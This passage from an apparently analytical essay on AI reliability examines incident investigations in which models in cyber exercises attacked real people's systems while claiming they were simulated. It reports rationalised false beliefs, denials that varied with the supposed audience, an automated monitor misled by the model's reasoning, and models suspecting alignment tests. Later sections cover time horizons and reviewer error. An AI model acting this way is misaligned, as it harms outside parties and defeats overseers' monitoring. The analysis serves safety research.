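After 10 signs the odds are about even, and after 20 they favour the real internet by more than 1,000 to 1. A reasoner who goes back to the original odds for each new sign will conclude every time that a simulation is 500 times as likely, and can dismiss all the signs. In practice the signs are not fully independent, since an elaborate enough simulation would produce many of them together. But the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

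The model's answers also changed as it became more committed to the plan. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, around its 1,400th action. Later, the software that manages long sessions replaced the earlier text with a summary, and the figure rose back to about 40%. A summary contains no new evidence, so the model's view seems to have depended partly on how its own earlier text had framed the situation.

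How often the model acknowledged possible harm also depended on who would read its answer. It did so 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. A different audience is no reason to change one's mind about the facts, so at least some of the denials were probably insincere. Anthropic cautions that the effect is not large.

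Other answers contradicted each other. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and faced the same challenge, it insisted 56% of the time that the environment was certainly simulated, and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time.

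### Whether the belief guided the action

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. To test this, the researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system such as genuine certificate details, and let it continue from there. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the researchers added evidence of a real system, evidence of a simulation, or neither.

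The model's behavior clearly changed only when a line in the output explicitly stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. It then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its beliefs about reality therefore had some influence, but it acted as though it could continue unless it was certain that the situation was real. A careful person who saw a 5% chance of attacking real people would stop and find out. Anthropic calls this second failure recklessness, and a more accurate estimate of the probability would not have fixed it.

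Being partway through a task also seems to have made the model less likely to stop. It stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the exercise's limits, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own activity.

The researchers also looked for hidden doubts in the model's activations. A tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning described it as simulated. The tool's output can include fabrications, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

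### Was "this is a simulation" a sincere report?

If we define a belief as an answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, Mythos 5 probably had no settled belief early in the run, when its answers varied. By the time it published the package, it denied any real-world effect almost every time, so "this is a simulation" looks like a sincere report of a false belief. A test that compared its statements with its beliefs might have found a problem early on but passed the model when it did the damage.

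Even then, the belief is strange. The model's answers depended on who was listening, which suggests some concealment. The belief could also change without changing what the model did, so it hardly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a model use its beliefs. We can't tell from the evidence how much of this was delusion and how much was pretence.

The July account wrongly treated the model's written reasoning as a direct record of its beliefs. That reasoning also consists of reports, which can be inaccurate or insincere. Before calling a report sincere, investigators would need at least to vary the questions and the supposed audience, and to check whether changing the evidence changes what the model does.

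Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the transcript led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%.

### A model that investigated and still got it wrong

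An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, took more care. Its exercise was disrupted when the target machine shut down automatically. The model then came across the real internet and used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether that internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

This was the kind of effort that Williams's virtue of Accuracy requires, but the model weighed the results unevenly. It read 31% of them as signs of a real system, while a separate instance that saw each result on its own read 66% that way. When the researchers replayed the investigation, the model concluded that the system was simulated 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke. The model later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

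In July, Anthropic had noted that only this model, the most recent of the three, stopped on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. The replays weakened that suggestion. They started from the moment when the model had recognised the company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. It never did so when the researchers made the company look fictional, and always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted its bias when they pointed it out, and it changed its conclusion in 28% of its answers.

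The replays also suggest why the model was biased. When the instructions let it abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Without that option, it could reconcile finishing the task with not attacking strangers only by concluding that the internet was simulated. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it left them alone but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

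Claude Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, since its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given it, it always conceded that nobody had. In this case the belief did guide the model's actions. Adding a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to give up, but a fault in the test prevented it.

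### A second investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026, after testers deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those 10 runs, out of 43 it did in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and described the people involved as "personas". AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

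Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

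The same model could give an accurate answer about an action and take the action anyway. Six of the seven models in this experiment often did so. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

They also examined the arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, which is hard to explain by a lack of ability.

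All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the task continue. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers may have noticed bad arguments for the wrong answer more easily because they knew the maintainer was real, but this would not explain the differences between models.

### Whether newer models reason better

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated exercises to compare models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The AISI column shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The tests differ too much for comparisons across a row to be meaningful.

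| Model | Anthropic's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
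| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's test they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which makes Mythos 5 the outlier. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each more capable release. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because weaker models held back for practical reasons. For instance, GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not completing an attack were mainly obstacles rather than possible harm.

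These rates do not measure false beliefs. In every harmful run in Anthropic's test, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. GPT-6 Astra was also right when it stated, in 89% of its AISI runs, that its tools' results were fabricated.

In a separate, more direct test of reasoning, Anthropic put its models through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Models from the Claude 4 series up to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 1.6. Scores clearly improved overall, although Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

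### Capability or training

Targeted training explains at least part of the improvement. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 developed from the same partly trained model, which had an average score of 5.2. The released version scored 4.1. The other version, which had more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, scored 2.8. Some of these tasks have an impossible goal, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Because both versions started from the same model, a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the difference in their scores.

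The company had trained a version of Mythos 5 on early examples of such tasks, but released a version trained without them because staff found it more usable. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. There is no comparable evidence that greater capability by itself reduces biased reasoning. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, was among the least biased, but Mythos 5 was more biased than its less capable predecessor.

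The training records only partly support the idea of strategic delusion. Automated classifiers found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes. The most common form, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was an argument that the tests would not check something. If training strongly rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more frequent, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. However, the classifiers looked for cases where a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. A model that had sincerely stopped seeing the constraint would have no need to argue around it, so the classifiers could miss the delusion that Evans and colleagues described.

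Anthropic suggests another possible cause, which doesn't require training to reward false beliefs. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Mythos 5 may have carried this assumption into a situation where it was false, an example of distribution shift. More capability would not necessarily correct the assumption, because it was usually accurate during training.

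### Beliefs about being tested

Newer models may also behave better in these tests because they realise what the tests are for. Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned a possible *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later Claude models, which took few or no unsanctioned actions, suspected such a test much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

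The later models were in a test, so their suspicions were accurate. That does not show that they can tell a test from real work, since some models also say during ordinary use that they are in a simulation.

Suppose one session in ten is a test, and a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of tests and 80% of real jobs. In 1,000 sessions, it will suspect a test correctly 90 times and wrongly 720 times, so about 89% of its suspicions will be false. In the laboratory, where every session is a test, none of its suspicions will be false. To find out whether such a model's beliefs about its situation are accurate, testers would also have to measure them during real work.

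## New situations and harder tasks

A model trained mostly in simulations is usually right to assume that it is in one, but that assumption is wrong if a tester accidentally connects it to the real internet. *Distribution shift* is this kind of difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. It gives us reason to doubt premise 2, that accuracy improves on the questions that matter as well as on average.

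A shift toward unfamiliar cases can make a system much less accurate even if the system itself doesn't change. Suppose a model is wrong in 0.5% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If one case in 100 is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is about 0.8%. If a crisis raises that share to 80 in 100, the error rate rises to about 24%.

### Situations that happen once

High-stakes situations are especially likely to be unfamiliar. Bank failures and industrial accidents are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and many happen only once in a particular form. High-stakes situations may also give little feedback. If an agent warns that wiping a server would destroy the only copy of some records, the operator will probably leave the server alone, and nobody learns whether the warning was right. An adversary, such as the thief with the photograph, will also look for situations the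 system's designers did not foresee.

Accuracy is also hard to measure in rare situations. To be 95% confident that a system errs in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 independent cases in a row without an error. If a kind of crisis has happened three times and the system judged all three correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

Bengio (2024) warns that people cannot risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about the harm that actions could cause. Developers can't easily train such errors away, because collecting examples would mean causing catastrophes.

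A defender of premise 2 can reply that a capable system needs less experience. People learn to restore databases partly by getting it wrong, but someone who understands databases well makes fewer mistakes while learning, and an agent can make its mistakes on a spare machine. This helps, but a rehearsal on a spare machine tests only what somebody thought to include. If the key that decrypts the backup is stored only on the old server, the restoration will work in a rehearsal while that server is still running, then fail when it is needed after the server is gone.

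### New combinations and new concepts

Some unfamiliar situations only combine familiar facts in a new way. An agent that knows how a database locks its files, and how a copying program treats locked files, can work out what happens when the program tries to copy the database, even if no training text describes it. Other situations require a concept that the agent does not have.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier faced both kinds of problem. He explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Einstein's general relativity, which treats gravity as a curving of space and time, eventually provided the right explanation. Le Verrier was no less able or sincere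 about Vulcan than about Neptune, and calculating more carefully with Newton's theory would not have helped him.

A reasoner can raise the probability only of explanations it has thought of. If it gives three explanations a third each and the evidence rules out two, it will be certain of the third, even if the truth is something else. It can guard against this by reserving some probability for "something I have not thought of". Suppose it starts with 30% for each explanation and 10% in reserve. If the evidence rules out two explanations and otherwise favours neither the third nor the unknown, it ends up 75% sure of the third and 25% sure that it is missing something. But it has little basis for choosing the size of the reserve, which should depend on how often reasoners like it lack the right concept in similar situations.

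There is no sharp line between combining existing ideas and forming new concepts. Einstein built general relativity with a geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier, so a system that is very good at combining ideas may also arrive at some new concepts.

Measurements show that a model's skill on one kind of material doesn't reliably predict its skill on another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software and research, partly because the models misread what was on the screen. Rabanser and colleagues' tests on web research and airline customer service showed that calibration also transfers badly. Neither result shows exactly how models perform on material they have never seen, because developers rarely disclose everything in their training data.

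### Harder tasks for better systems

An agent can also keep making mistakes because people keep giving it harder work. An operator who once asked for a single script may ask a better agent to rebuild the whole backup system. If the work gets harder as fast as the agent improves, its error rate may not fall, even though it would now do the old work almost perfectly.

Models themselves may also attempt more. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided questions, for example by declining to answer or changing the subject. The later ones, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, answered more questions correctly, but they avoided far fewer and often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. These models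 are now several years old, and the pattern is not inevitable, since Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable and usually abstains when it doesn't have the answer.

### The constant-failure-rate model

The effect of harder tasks is easiest to calculate with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. It uses an agent's *time horizon*, which METR defines as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the agent completes half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the agent itself usually works faster. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent with a horizon of *T* succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability

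P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. It assumes that a task consists of many steps, that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, and that any failure ruins the task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

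In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. By Ord's formula, such an agent would succeed:

- 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours;
- 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes;
- 99.9% of the time on tasks of about 2.3 minutes.

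An agent that can do more than three days of skilled work half the time would therefore be very reliable only on short jobs.

The formula also shows how harder tasks can cancel an improvement. If people always choose tasks that are a fixed fraction *c* of the agent's horizon, so that *t* = *cT*, the chance of success is 2^(−*c*), however long the horizon becomes. When *c* is about a third, one task in five fails.

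People will probably keep giving agents the old tasks and add new ones. Suppose an agent with a 2-hour horizon does 1,000 one-hour tasks and fails about 293 of them. A later agent with a 27-hour horizon fails only about 25 of the same tasks. But its users also give it 200 tasks of 20 hours each, which they would not have given the earlier agent, and it fails about 80 of those. The overall failure rate falls from 29% to 9%, but about three quarters of the later agent's failures are on the 20-hour tasks.

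People don't have to choose tasks this way. An operator who requires 99% reliability can limit the agent to 23-minute jobs. Reliability on tasks of a fixed length also improves quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80% success had been doubling about as fast as those at 50%, roughly every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, agents would reach 99% reliability on a task about four years after they reached 50%. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would shorten that gap to about 22 months.

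A failed task produces a false report only if the agent claims success. The time horizon measures only the quality of the work, so an agent that learns to recognise its failures can narrow the gap even if its time horizon stays the same.

### How well the model fits

Ord's formula predicts that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates are lower, and the difference was much larger for the most capable of these three models:

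| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, by Ord's formula | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from Ord. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts. The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's (2026) analysis of how much its results depend on statistical choices. If the same one-to-ten ratio held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the agent would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 2.6 hours.

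The curve METR fits accounts for part of the difference. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR's analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon was still below Ord's prediction.

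Ord's formula and METR's curve both imply that errors almost vanish when a task is short enough, but Hamilton (2026) argues that even the best systems have a base rate of random error. Hamilton's claim fits the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, on which leading models sometimes failed questions that almost anyone could answer.

Hamilton also replaced Ord's formula with a more flexible one, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, this is Ord's constant-rate formula. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6. The change makes high reliability look even further off. With *k* at 0.6 and a horizon of 27 hours, 80% success requires tasks of about 4.1 hours instead of 8.7, and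 99% success requires tasks of about 84 seconds instead of 23 minutes.

The 84-second figure is a rough estimate. Ord notes that the METR and Hamilton curves fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

### Whether agents fail at random or on particular tasks

A mix of hard and easy tasks can also produce a falling curve, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. An agent will complete about 75% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete 56% of two-hour tasks (0.75 squared), but with this mix it completes 62%. The failure rate seems to fall with task length, although it is constant within every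 task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's could occur even if the failure rate rose within each task.

Running the same task twice helps test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at a two-hour task, or 62% of the time in this example. Zhao applied a test based on this idea to METR's data. In the older release, the results for five leading models were evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The question remains open because the data cannot confirm the test's assumptions, including that tasks of different lengths are equally varied in difficulty.

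METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 would complete could get far better reliability than Ord's formula suggests. This again requires discrimination, and agents have improved more slowly at that than at the tasks themselves.

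Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, though beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. If so, cutting a job from 23 minutes to 2.3 would make an AI system only slightly more likely to succeed, whereas under Ord's formula it should reduce failures tenfold.

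The human times are uncertain as well. When METR (2026) expanded its collection of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, so the evidence that agents are improving quickly is much better than the evidence for any particular horizon.

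### Evidence that reasoning transfers

People who expect the gap to close can argue that capable systems learn general methods, such as testing a guess or looking for a counterexample, and apply them to problems they have not seen before. The progress of 2026 considerably strengthens this argument.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new during the test. Its small interactive environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but a model cannot memorise solutions to environments it has not seen, so at least some of what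 it learned must have carried over to the new ones.

Mathematics provides even stronger evidence, because nobody knew the answers. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, and a system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have given 2 as the answer. That month, AI also helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

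These results refute the claim that models are reliable only on problems like those in their training. They also weaken the worry about new concepts, since hard proofs often need ideas that earlier mathematicians lacked. But they support premise 2 less than they seem to, because both kinds of problem let a system discover its mistakes. In ARC-AGI-3, the environment responds to every move, so a player can notice a wrong guess and revise it. In mathematics, a system can discard failed attempts and publish the one that passes a proof checker.

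Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. With a reliable checker, the model can still be an excellent source of theorems, because the checker rejects the other 999. Without one, 99.9% of the model's sincere claims to have found a proof would be false. Real models are probably much better than this, but the gap between sincere and accurate reports depends on how often a single report is right, and solved problems only show what a system can eventually find.

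### Answers that nobody can check

Many important questions can't be tested this way. If a company asks whether to merge with a rival, it makes the decision once and never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

General reasoning should help here too, since a model that has learned to look for counterexamples can look for them in a business plan. But much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR included some tasks of this kind in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical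 arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, so the weakness looks more like a lag than a fixed limit.

Ordinary work falls between a theorem and a merger in how easily its results can be checked. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, because each one has a clearly stated goal and a program can score the result. It had earlier found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Code can pass every test and still lack the documentation a colleague would need to use it.

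Models' time horizons may be much shorter in real research work than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on research work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

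Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. The comparison also uses horizons extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured directly by METR. Staff may also save their hardest problems for the newest model, which would partly explain the short internal horizons. Even so, these objections would have to account for a factor of more than 30 before we could infer much from a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks about how often an agent is right at work.

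## Whether the remaining errors are harder to catch

A false report usually does harm only if someone acts on it before anyone catches the error. The *undetected error rate* is the share of all reports that are false and that reviewers miss. It equals the share of reports that are false multiplied by the share of false reports that reviewers miss, so it can stay high even as systems make fewer mistakes, if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Premise 4 is that reviewers catch at least as large a share of the remaining errors as before.

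### Mistakes that look right

Developers fix mistakes they notice, and training penalises answers that a grader can see are wrong. The remaining mistakes therefore tend to look right. Suppose an agent makes 100 false reports in every 1,000. Sixty are obviously wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other 40 are plausible, and reviewers catch 30%. In total, they catch 66 and miss 34. Developers then eliminate 50 of the obvious errors and 10 of the plausible ones. Reviewers now catch 18 of the remaining 40 and miss 22.

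The catch rate has fallen from 66% to 45%, so premise 4 is false in this example, but fewer errors get through. Removing errors can't by itself increase the number that people miss. That number rises only if the system makes new errors, its old ones become more convincing, or people check less carefully.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models make more convincing mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the researchers describe its errors as subtle. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. Weaker agents made more mistakes, some of which an expert would have spotted at once, such as applying formulas for five dimensions to a problem in four. This comparison is the researchers' impression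 of a small number of errors, not a measurement.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. The readers, mostly three small language models, judged each answer first on its own and then with the explanation. When they had correctly rejected a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem, they still rejected it after reading the explanation 72 to 77% of the time if the answer came from one of three small models, but only 26 to 50% of the time if it came from one of four stronger models.

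Those percentages are less reliable than they look because the stronger models got only 2 to 7% of the problems wrong. That left few mistakes to judge, and any error in the answer key would count as a very convincing mistake. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the stronger models, was also an exception on competition mathematics, where raters caught its mistakes about as often as those of the small models. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without the explanations and 81% with them. This suggests that the explanations did not help the students, but it doesn't show that people miss stronger models' mistakes more often.

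### Reviewers who know less than the system

A reviewer who knows more than the system can correct it. Suppose a system is right on 80% of questions and a reviewer on 90%, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they disagree 260 times, and the reviewer is right in 180 of those cases. If the system's accuracy rises to 98% and the reviewer's stays the same, they disagree 116 times, and the system is right in 98 of those cases. A reviewer who knows these figures and has to choose between the two answers will accept the system's every time, so all 20 of its errors will go uncorrected.

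Those 116 disagreements include 18 of the system's 20 errors, so the reviewer can examine them more closely before choosing. But a typical problem in *TheoPhysEval* would take a world expert up to about a day without AI, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of its 50 problems.

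### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. The miss rates come from *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, and the last column follows from them.

| Images with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
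|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It cancels part of the benefit of having fewer errors, though far from all of it in this experiment. Without the effect, searchers at the lowest rate would have missed fewer than one target per 1,000 images instead of three.

The effect also occurs in clinical practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

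*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated *sensitivity*, how well searchers can tell targets from other things, from the *criterion*, how much evidence they need before they report a target. Making targets rarer raised the criterion a great deal but had no reliable effect on sensitivity, so searchers could still recognise targets but were less willing to report them. The combined estimate is probably somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

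Some of these findings suggest the effect would be weaker for people reviewing AI output. It was larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, and someone who approves an AI system's report rarely finds out so quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses came from answering too fast, and that searchers caught them when they could correct their last response. A programmer reviewing code can also go back and correct a mistake. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so expertise may not protect reviewers.

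The larger difference is that a searcher usually recognises a target on seeing it, whereas a reviewer can look straight at a faulty line of code without noticing the fault. In the terms of these experiments, plausible errors reduce a reviewer's sensitivity, and rare errors raise the reviewer's criterion for reporting an error. As systems improve, reviewers may face both problems at once.

Unfamiliar kinds of error may be the hardest to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from Airport Scanner, a video game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned to look for invented citations may overlook a kind of mistake that turns up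 once a year.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped searchers find more rare targets was to include short periods in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. This also led to more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes some success with planting known targets, but the benefit depended on how often searchers had seen that target planted. A company could plant known errors among an agent's reports to keep its reviewers alert, though this would probably help them most with the kinds of error it planted.

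### Asking a second model

A second model can check the first one's work without tiring, and may have as much knowledge, but it helps only if it does not make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

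More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing a mistake. Whatever their cause, shared mistakes can distort how models grade one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they had in common. It also underrated more accurate models, marking their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

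Adding more models does not reliably solve the problem. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions, collecting 25 answers per question from each model (*Consensus is Not Verification*, 2026; published at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*). They tried five ways of combining the answers, such as taking the majority or giving confident answers more weight. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, all five methods did no better than chance.

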